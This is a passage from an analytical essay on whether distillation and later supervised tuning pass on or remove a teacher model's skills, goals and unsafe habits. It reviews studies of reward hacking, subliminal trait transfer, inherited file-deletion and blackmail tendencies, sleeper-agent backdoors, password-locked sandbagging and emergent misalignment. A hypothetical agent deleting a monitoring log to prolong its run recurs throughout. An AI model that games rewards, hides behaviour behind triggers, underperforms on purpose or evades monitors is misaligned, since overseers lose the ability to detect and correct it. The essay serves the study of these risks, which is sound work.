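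Here $y$ is the text B wrote, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $h_t$ is everything before token $t$, $v$ runs over every possible next token, and $p_A$ is the teacher's probability. The inner sum is a KL divergence, called "reverse" because it averages over the student's probabilities rather than the teacher's.

If B opens the wrong file at step 12, A's probabilities at step 13 indicate how to continue from there. The idea goes back to DAgger, a 2011 algorithm by Stéphane Ross and colleagues, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into.

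Comparing every possible token takes a lot of computation, so the most common version uses only the token B actually wrote, according to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026). The weight on that token is $\log p_A - \log p_\theta$. If B gave it a probability of 0.5 and A gives it 0.05, the weight is about −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.2 for B and 0.8 for A, the weight is about 1.4 and the token becomes more likely. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) points out that this update has the form of a policy gradient, with the weight in place of a reward.

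The Qwen team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teachers' text. These are the results, with GPU-hours for the added step:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

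Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this efficiency to the amount of feedback, since reinforcement learning gets one number per attempt while distillation gets a signal at every token. That figure presumably leaves out the computing used to train the teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Distillation also reportedly raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged, but the test has 30 questions, so the gain amounts to one question.

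*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures more cleanly how much a student gains from a reward-trained teacher. In one experiment, the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. The student's average score on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, compared with the teacher's 39.3%. It gained about 88% of what reinforcement learning had added, without an answer checker in its own training. The results are for single answers to mathematics problems, and starting from the same weights may have made the transfer easier.

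Training made the student more reliable but did not help it solve any new problems. The researchers drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and checked doubtful ones by hand. The initial student solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained student solved 65 of those and no others.

In another experiment, the student, a small base model, learned to exploit its teacher, Qwen3-4B. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hardly ever wrote such text (2.1% and 0%) but gave it high scores when the student wrote it. Cui, Yan and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they reduced it by excluding answers that hit the length limit from training. Reward hacking, one of the harms a training limit might aim to prevent, can therefore occur even when a developer doesn't reward outcomes.

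The horizon is very short compared with that of outcome reward. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, split the full gradient of this kind of loss into two parts. The local part concerns disagreement with the teacher at the current token, and the other part credits the token for later disagreements. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that in practice developers use only the local part, which corresponds to a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$. This can lower performance. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task where the local part alone leads to an average reward of 1/3 and the full gradient leads to 2/5.

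But a short horizon for B offers little protection if A learned over 200 steps, because A's probabilities already reflect which actions eventually led to reward. Farquhar and colleagues saw cheating return when their overseer scored each step using final outcomes, and a teacher trained on outcomes could plausibly have the same effect.

### When a teacher and a reward share one objective

Wang and colleagues' method, Distilled RL, is harder to classify as imitation or reinforcement learning. It scores each attempt against the average of several, as in the repair example. But in a successful attempt, it multiplies the score at each token by how much more probable that token is under the teacher than under the student.

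Suppose a successful attempt has three tokens, and the ratios of the teacher's probability to the student's are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The method divides each ratio by their geometric mean, 0.5, and gets weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. (It also caps extreme ratios.) The teacher thus changes how credit is divided among the tokens, but not how much credit there is overall. In failed attempts every token has a weight of 1, because otherwise the tokens with the highest ratios would be penalized most.

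On ten mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 31.7% before training, 35.3% after on-policy distillation, 36.9% after reinforcement learning and 40.0% after Distilled RL. Despite its name, Distilled RL seems to belong with outcome-reward methods, because it would have nothing to learn from without the test results. Removing the teacher would turn it into ordinary reinforcement learning.

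*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) is closer to the boundary between imitation and reinforcement learning. It starts from on-policy distillation and makes a temporary update, then samples new attempts to estimate which token weights would raise the task reward. It then discards the temporary update and distils again with the adjusted weights. The method would still be distillation without the reward, but the reward determines how much weight each part of the teacher's feedback gets.

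The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a reinforcement learning algorithm teaches a model to imitate. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO, but rewards the model at each step for how closely its next step resembles an expert's. If the two steps contain 10 elements each and 8 match, the reward is 2 × 8 / 20 = 0.8.

### Four properties that matter more than the name

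We learn more about a method from four details than from whether it is called imitation or reinforcement learning. They are whether outcomes are used to select or weight the data, whose attempts the learner trains on, how many rounds there are, and the horizon over which success is judged.

| Method | Do outcomes select or weight the data? | Whose attempts? | Rounds | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
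| Copying all of A's attempts | No | A's | One | None |
| Copying A's successes | Yes | A's | One | Whole attempt |
| Return-labelled imitation | Yes, through labels | Usually a fixed collection | Usually one | Rest of the attempt |
| Expert iteration | Yes | Learner's | Several | Whole attempt |
| On-policy distillation | No | Learner's | Many | Usually one token |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | Not in the reward | Learner's, from points in an expert's solution | Many | One step |
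| Distilled RL | Yes | Learner's | Many | Whole attempt |
| Ordinary outcome reward | Yes | Learner's | Many | Up to the whole attempt |

The effect of selecting successful attempts compounds with each round. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts cheat by rewriting the tests, which always works, while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Each round of copying the successes multiplies the odds of cheating by five. After one round, a perfect copy would cheat in about 5% of its attempts, which a developer might miss. After four rounds, it would cheat in about 86%. In a single round of training on A's attempts, B can learn only tricks that A already used, but a model that keeps making its own attempts can discover new ones and learn to repeat them.

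The horizon depends on the filter as well as the loss. If the developer keeps attempts that pass tests run after step 200, the first action gets as much credit as the last, as it would with an outcome reward and $\gamma = 1$. If an overseer instead judges each action when the model takes it, without waiting for the result, and the developer keeps the actions judged good, the horizon is one step, even though the next-token training is the same in both cases.

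## Whether goals and unsafe habits pass to the student along with skills

Model B can learn to carry out long repairs by imitating model A. It might also adopt A's goals, which limits on reinforcement learning are in large part meant to prevent. Michael Cohen, lead author of the *Science* proposal, has argued with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind that imitation is probably safe, but their argument is about imitating people.

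In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. Since an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, it will probably not do this.

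The argument is much weaker if we replace the human with A. Billions of people have lived, some with great power, and none has taken over the world. A hasn't either, but it has only repaired software in settings its developer controls. We also have no reason to assume that A would avoid causing human extinction. We can conclude only that a good copy of A is probably safe if A is safe, and that better imitation makes B more dangerous if A is dangerous.

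Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents. The distinction is reasonable for a model trained on human text, but a regulator who identified imitation learners by their loss function would also exempt B.

### Could an imitator contain a planner of its own?

Much of the paper responds to people who think imitating humans could still be dangerous. Most of them worry that a good imitator might contain a goal-directed subroutine, which could take over the model's behaviour to pursue its own goals.

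In a version that Cohen and Hutter take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, so the model develops a part that makes these choices to improve its predictions. That part might then seek control of the world's resources to improve them further. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part only needs to model how its choices affect the current computation. A model in which its choices also affect the planet would be more complicated, and none of the part's observations would support it.

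In another version, from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a subroutine imitates well during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter doubt that the subroutine would have any reason to think its world continues after the next update to the weights. They also argue that training would tend to gradually remove the subroutine, because all it contributes during training is trivial approval of the output from the part that does the imitating. They concede that this last point depends on the network's architecture and isn't conclusive.

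These replies remain fairly strong for B, because neither depends on who wrote the training text. They are a little weaker under on-policy distillation, where B's commands may run during training and B receives the results. Even there, a subroutine has little use for those results if the loss covers only the next token.

Two of their other replies do depend on the teacher. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn "accomplish X optimally" instead of "accomplish X as a human would", because the first is often a simpler rule. Cohen and Hutter answer that human actions are easy to distinguish from optimal ones, and that it is unclear how anyone could build a dataset of optimal actions when people can't recognise them. But training A with outcome reward and keeping only its successes is a crude way to build one. A's successes still contain detours and blunders, so a good imitator could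 tell them from optimal actions, but the difference shrinks as A improves.

Yudkowsky also argued that a model able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain such reasoning somewhere. Cohen and Hutter respond that human reasoning of this kind is "a bit lazy", and that a plan inside the model does nothing unless something carries it out. B, however, has to reproduce A's planning, which training on reward has improved, and the software around B runs the commands B outputs. If A were working towards some distant result, a faithful copy of A would be dangerous even without a subroutine that had goals of its own.

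How faithful B would be in this respect is a question for experiments, since B has seen A repair software and nothing else.

### Telling a habit from a goal

Suppose that over many 200-step attempts, A learned to delete a monitoring log because attempts tended to end early when the log filled up. B could learn from A the skill of deleting a log, or the habit of deleting logs wherever it finds them. It could also learn to pursue a distant result, keeping its run going, with deletion as one means among others.

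A tester can check for the skill by asking B to delete a log. The tester can check for the habit by giving B tasks that neither require nor forbid deletion and counting how often B deletes something. The tester has to change what deletion achieves to check for the goal. If a second machine keeps a copy of the log, a model with only the habit deletes the local file and continues, while a model with the goal of a longer run looks for the copy. If deleting the log stops the run, the model with only the habit still deletes it, while the model with the goal leaves it alone.

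The video-game experiment with the moved coin worked the same way. We can't distinguish a habit from a goal by counting bad actions in the original setting, because either could produce the same count. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments so far, which mostly count bad actions.

### Subliminal learning

The best-known experiments on inherited dispositions are in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2025. In the main experiments, a teacher model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, writes only sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers acquires the trait, even when the researchers first remove any reference to it from the numbers. They call this subliminal learning.

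*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the teacher is told "You are obsessed with cats" and then asked to continue a list such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained on the teacher's lists may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when later asked for its favourite animal. Students have also acquired harmful behaviour this way. According to Nature Asia, the traits in the study were simple and the mechanism remains unclear.

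Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. A theorem in the paper about a single small training step helps to explain why.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start. The teacher takes one small step $\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$ to reduce some loss $L$, for instance one that is low when the model likes owls. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on some unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, for a small change in its weights. The teacher's outputs on that input have then moved by about $J\Delta$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Comparing the directions of the two steps gives

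$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input, and to a first approximation it never raises $L$.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The numbers it writes depend only on the first weight, and its preference for owls depends on both. Training increases both of the teacher's weights by 0.1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's numbers changes only its first weight, also by 0.1, so it acquires part of the preference for owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$ and a different gap to close, so its step could be in any direction relative to the teacher's.

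The theorem gives the direction of the pull but not its size, which may often be too small to matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concerns LoRA, a form of tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small correction to them. According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a company's review of the research, the effect in these experiments was strongest for medium-sized corrections and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on using the same system prompt or chat format in training and testing. OpenAI doesn't give details of how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original results with its models have the same explanation.

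Penligent also summarises research that explains subliminal learning through directions in a model's internal activations. Traits that such a direction represented poorly were less likely to transfer. A liking for owls could plausibly correspond to a single direction, but nobody knows whether the pursuit of a result 200 steps away does.

### Students that lose their teacher's restraint

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a more worrying trait, compliance with harmful requests, passes from teacher to student. They used the finding that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. Subtracting that direction makes the model comply without retraining.

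They did this at five strengths to two small models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had each altered teacher answer harmless prompts. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on each set of answers. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. Finally, they tested every model on 100 harmful requests. These are the percentages of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers at the four greater strengths:

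| Strength of the change | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio is the student's increase relative to the control student, divided by the teacher's increase relative to the unaltered teacher. At the greatest strength, it was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 0.61, for Qwen and (33 − 2) / (97 − 1), or about 0.32, for Llama. Qwen's students gradually became less safe, while Llama's hardly changed until the teacher had lost nearly all its restraint.

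The control students rule out the possibility that training on harmless answers alone weakened refusals. But Konig and colleagues didn't alter the teachers in a random direction, so we don't know whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The altered teachers may also have answered the harmless prompts in a visibly different way. At the strongest alteration, 19% of the Llama teacher's test outputs were degenerate. Finally, the students lost a restraint, which is different from gaining a goal.

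### A habit of deleting files

The study closest to B's situation is *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026). It tuned its main teacher, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the correct response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as reading files and generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe". The student, a fresh copy of Llama, was trained on the remaining plans.

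The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or take a milder action like archiving it. In a second test, the agent had up to eight turns and could look things up before deciding what to do.

Two control students show how much of the effect comes from the teacher's habit. One learned from a teacher tuned on random benign tasks. The other learned from a teacher tuned on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. The figures are percentages:

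| Model | Destructive first action, one turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the one-turn test, the student of the random-task teacher also became much more destructive. Dang and colleagues think this is because all the tuned teachers wrote terse plans, which taught their students to commit to an action immediately. When the agents could investigate first, both control students started with a destructive action about as rarely as untuned Llama. The deleting teacher's student started with one 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action teacher's student, which is good evidence that the habit itself passed through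 the filter.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds gave destructive rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the one-turn test. In a more realistic test with real shell commands, a student whose teacher had a different unsafe habit showed that habit in 2 of 26 cases, which could be chance.

It isn't clear how the student learns the habit despite the filter. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, including every plan for some prompts. The pattern of missing plans might carry information, in which case an inspector could approve every remaining plan and still miss the problem. But transfer also occurred with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data. Adding an AI auditor to the filter removed only one more plan out of 1,200 and did not reduce the transfer.

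Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans. It chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for untuned Qwen. This rise of 9.3 points could be a habit passing between unrelated models, but it may have nothing to do with deletion. Llama gained more, 15.2 points, from the random-task teacher in the same test, and they report no such control for Qwen.

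Two further results suggest that the students acquired a habit rather than a goal. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, most of the students destroyed something no more than 3% of the time. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. The researchers caution that this teacher had learned its behaviour less strongly, which could also explain the result.

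### Traits that cross between model families

Two sets of experiments suggest that dispositions can pass between models with different starting weights, so choosing a different base model may not be enough for B's developer to avoid them.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment with Gemini 3 Flash before its supervised tuning. The researchers tuned it on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then tested whether it would blackmail someone in a contrived office scenario or doubt that the year was really 2026. Both traits appeared when the answers came from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. With other teachers, the student's scores broadly followed the teacher's. The researchers think subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting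 weights from the student.

The blackmail depended mainly on 540 role-play prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the other models' answers eliminated the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers interpret this to mean that Gemini has a general tendency to role-play, which the student picks up and which leads to blackmail. When they deleted the clearest examples, the student seems to have picked up the tendency from milder ones.

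Arthur Conmy repeated some of this with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. His teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run. A small Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. Training on them raised the rate from about 5% to 26% in Nvidia's much larger Nemotron, which had already been through chat training. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left Nemotron's rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

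In the blackmail experiments, Conmy saw transfer almost only when the scenario gave the model a goal and set up a conflict over it. The student became more willing to use blackmail for a goal it had just been given, which is dangerous but doesn't require it to have inherited a goal.

### The case for leaving dispositions behind

Distillation could also remove bad dispositions. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes a hypothetical model that can become capable only by training in environments where it often cheats for reward, and this training leads it to scheme against its developer. The developer could tune the model to stop cheating on a chosen set of tasks, record its work on them, remove any remaining cheating from the records and train the original base model on the rest. If cheating caused the scheming, the student might learn the skills without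 learning to scheme.

Filtering the strong model's recorded attempts before training the student may be easier than filtering during the original training. A model can still learn useful skills from attempts in which it also cheats, so removing them all could mean losing some of those skills. Reinforcement learning would also reward any cheats the filter missed, pushing the model toward cheats that are harder to catch. Once the strong model exists, its developer can choose which tasks to record and can check the results carefully.

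Redwood Research also hopes, more speculatively, that the student would learn to predict a range of agents that could have produced the records, instead of becoming one coherent agent with one plan. Some of those agents would be worse at scheming, and so easier to catch.

The proposal could fail if some bad examples are too subtle for the filter to catch. It could also fail if the records contain so much information about the teacher that training on them rebuilds a similar structure in the student, even if no single record shows anything wrong. Or training any sufficiently capable model may produce a schemer, whatever the data. Redwood Research calls techniques of this kind "mildly to moderately promising", which seems about right.

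Distilling back into the teacher's own base model is especially efficient, but the student then shares the teacher's starting weights, which is the condition under which subliminal learning occurs. Using a different base model should largely avoid that problem, though the Gemini and Nemotron experiments suggest that some traits would still pass to the student.

In any case, B's developer isn't following Redwood Research's plan. The developer filters for success rather than safety, which can concentrate the cheating that a safety filter would remove.

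The most publicised evidence that a teacher's dispositions do not pass to the student comes from CTGT, a San Francisco company. In July 2026 it reported on a finance model it had built from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B using DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids or distorts answers to questions that are politically sensitive in China. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes a test of whether the finance model had acquired this habit. The test used 152 matched pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and four AI judges scored the answers.

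On the main political questions, DeepSeek's model was 45.45 points more evasive about China than about the matching topics. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 0.43 points before training and −1.39 after, according to figures Penligent reproduces. Gorlla says every student stayed within one point of its base model, but these figures imply a change of 1.8 points. Either way, the change is tiny and away from the teacher's result.

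But the censorship had little chance to transfer in this training. DeepSeek's model wrote only short hints at the points where the student went wrong on finance problems. The student wrote the rest itself and trained on roughly the next 100 tokens. The two models had different starting weights, and the data contained nothing sensitive about China. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about a student like B, which trains on its teacher's complete trajectories.

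The title of Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* is also misleading. CTGT didn't undo any censorship, because its American base model showed almost none to begin with.

Conmy got a very different result when the student copied complete answers. He trained a small Llama base model on a Chinese Qwen model's answers to about 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of politically sensitive questions, compared with about 1% for the Llama before this training and about 44% for the teacher. Conmy's student saw far more of its teacher's writing than CTGT's did, and it was a small base model without an established way of answering questions. Either difference could explain the contrast. He also mentions follow-up work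 suggesting that more general political content in the data may be responsible.

Safe dispositions can also fail to transfer, so a developer can't assume that a well-behaved teacher will produce a well-behaved student. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained students on a teacher's refusals of harmful requests and found that they could afterward be tricked into harmful answers up to 16.6 percentage points more often.

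### Long-range goals remain untested

None of these experiments tested whether a student inherits a teacher's pursuit of a distant result. The owl-loving, unrestrained and file-deleting teachers got their traits from a prompt, a change to their activations or a small set of examples. The commercial teachers' traits may come partly from reinforcement learning, but nobody traced them to it. None of the researchers changed what the inherited behaviour achieved to see whether the student would try another way to get the same result.

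Existing results suggest different answers. In the Gemini experiments, a broad propensity seems to have passed through examples that hardly showed it, and a broad tendency to plan ahead for results might pass in the same way. But A might act on a dangerous goal only when it had a real opportunity, which ordinary repairs would not offer. The triggered deletion habit was also missing from the students' training data, and it did not transfer. I would guess that B picks up A's everyday habits more easily than a goal A has had no occasion to act on, but a single null result from a weakly trained teacher is little evidence for that.

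A proper test would start with two copies of one base model. Researchers would train one copy with outcome reward over long attempts and the other on the same tasks with an overseer judging each step. They would then change the environment, as in the log example, to confirm that only the first copy pursues a distant result. Next, they would collect ordinary work from both teachers, remove anything that shows the goal, and train students on each collection, some from the same base model and some from an unrelated one. Finally, they would test the students in the same changed environments. The experiment would need many training runs because the deletion results varied so much between seeds. Researchers would also have to deliberately create a teacher that demonstrably pursues a distant goal, and keep it contained.

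## What later supervised tuning hides and what it removes

Model C starts with all of model A's weights, so nothing has to be transferred between models. If C now chats pleasantly but repairs software badly, its chat tuning may have overwritten what A learned from reinforcement learning, or it may have left most of it intact but hidden.

### Three results and how to tell them apart

A skill or habit is masked if a changed prompt or a little retraining brings it back. It is degraded if it returns only after substantial retraining, and removed if relearning it takes as much training as learning it the first time.

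To tell these apart, a tester can retrain C and compare it with a control model that never had the skill. The right control would be A's pretrained base model with C's chat tuning but no reinforcement learning. Suppose the tester trains both on example repairs until each completes 60% of a test set, and C needs $n_C$ examples while the control needs $n_0$. The useful number is the ratio

$$r = \frac{n_C}{n_0}$$

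If the control needs 2,000 examples and C needs 20, $r$ is 0.01 and the tuning masked the skill. If C needs 800, $r$ is 0.4 and the tuning degraded the skill. If C also needs about 2,000, $r$ is about 1 and the tuning removed the skill. No natural cut-off separates masked from degraded, so a regulator who used the distinction would have to choose one.

Without the control, the tester can't tell reviving a behaviour from teaching it. This matters most for bad habits, because a few hundred examples of deleting logs might teach any model to delete logs. The result also depends on how well the tester retrains. A poor choice of learning rate (the size of each training step) could make a masked skill look gone, so failing to revive a skill is weaker evidence than succeeding.

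### Thin layers over old abilities

Early evidence mostly suggested that later tuning hides abilities rather than removing them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained tiny models on artificial tasks in which they could see what tuning had changed. In one task, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a letter occurs in a string, mostly from examples about the letter *a*. The researchers then tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred once more than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a* as before and adding 1. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to restore its ability to count *a*. Jain and colleagues call the small piece that tuning added a "wrapper".

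Jain and colleagues also ran a version of the retraining test. After 10,000 steps of tuning to count b, models that had often practised counting b in pretraining relearned to count a within about 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with little practice at b took about 3,000. A control that had learned only to count b took 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Jain and colleagues describe all the tuned models as reviving an old ability, but needing 3,000 steps when the control needed 4,500 looks more like degradation than masking.

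Their more realistic experiment used small models that write children's stories. The models learned in pretraining to write plot twists on request, and the researchers tuned them in several ways to stop. After tuning with one of these methods, a model wrote twists in only 12% of its stories, the same as a control that had never seen twist stories. The researchers then trained this model and the control to write twists. The tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories after 30 steps and 69% after 300, compared with 31% and 44% for the control, which had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on very few stories, but all six tuned models were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

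Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, asked how few examples it takes to restore a hidden skill. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so they knew the skill was there. They then tried to recover it without the password.

In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used.

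Reinforcement learning could also unlock the models, but less reliably. It failed in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward. A tester who tried to get C to make repairs again by rewarding success could have the same problem and wrongly conclude that the skill was gone.

The skills in these experiments may have been unusually easy to recover. A password lock is a simple switch, and Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models specifically on the tasks they later hid, which probably made the skills easier to bring back. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it afterwards. Models locked afterwards were harder to unlock if they had received more locking data. A long round of tuning might therefore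 hide A's skills more deeply than a short one, although even the models that were hardest to unlock needed only a fairly small number of demonstrations.

A locked model's hidden skill can also be recovered without retraining, by changing the model's internal activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) sets a few activations to the values they take in an "honest" reference, one that isn't hiding the skill. In eleven locked models of up to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance. It worked about as well on models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. However, the method needs a reference, and an inspector examining C may not have one unless the developer hands over A.

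### Behaviour behind a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden bad behaviour into models, then tried to train it away. Such a model might repair software as asked until a trigger phrase appears in its prompt, then sabotage the work. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could survive supervised tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the unsafe behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they passed the tests but kept the behaviour.

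*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) concludes from this that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, the prospects for removing deception that arises by accident are worse. That doesn't clearly follow. Hubinger and colleagues built the behaviour to appear only with its trigger, and ordinary training data contains no triggers, so little in it would push against the behaviour. A habit that A picked up from reward could appear in many kinds of ordinary work, where further training could act on it.

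Later results are more mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) took agents with triggered behaviour that nobody had designed to last and tuned them further on other data. Some lost the behaviour completely, some kept part of it and others kept all of it. Developers and critics therefore can't assume they know whether later tuning has removed a triggered behaviour.

### Safety training that covered only chat

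Anthropic's evidence is the closest to C in one respect, because the bad behaviour grew out of reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

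Anthropic then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic work, so chat-like tests alone would have missed it.

The safety training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, rather than supervised tuning. The pipeline's supervised stages came earlier. In one version, the models were trained on invented documents describing the cheats, then to imitate some programming transcripts, before reinforcement learning began. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried supervised tuning on records of the cheating, rewritten so that the prompt allowed the cheating, and again found misalignment, especially in agentic tests. Unlike C's tuning data, which is small talk, those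 records were full of cheating.

Anthropic's experiment shows that training on chat can miss misbehaviour in agentic work, but it doesn't settle whether supervised training on chat would miss as much. Supervised chat data would have the same gap, because it wouldn't contain any agentic work either. But supervised tuning tends to disturb behaviour outside its own subject more than reinforcement learning does, so it might disturb some of the misbehaviour too.

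It is also unclear how far the original finding generalises. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the original work with open models. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but its average over all the tests was 12.8%, and the largest model misbehaved little more than a version that had no chance to cheat. The experiments ended with the reinforcement learning, so they did not test what a later round of tuning would remove.

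Dubiński and colleagues tested supervised tuning on harmless chat, after a first stage that was also supervised. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and then tuned it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers used a system prompt to request answers in the form of code, which resembled the first stage, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher.

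Under the changed prompt, models trained on chat after insecure code still gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, or roughly ten in 2,400. GPT-4o models trained on a single mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat did so 25.0% of the time under the same prompt, and almost never without it. The later chat training therefore seems to have suppressed most of the triggered misbehaviour too, a better result for later tuning than the paper's emphasis suggests. But a changed prompt is only one way to look for masking, and a retraining test might bring back more of the misbehaviour.

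In practice, it is hard to know which prompt to try. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cue. An inspector would have to know about A to see that a long software repair is the obvious test for C.

### When the tuned model gets worse

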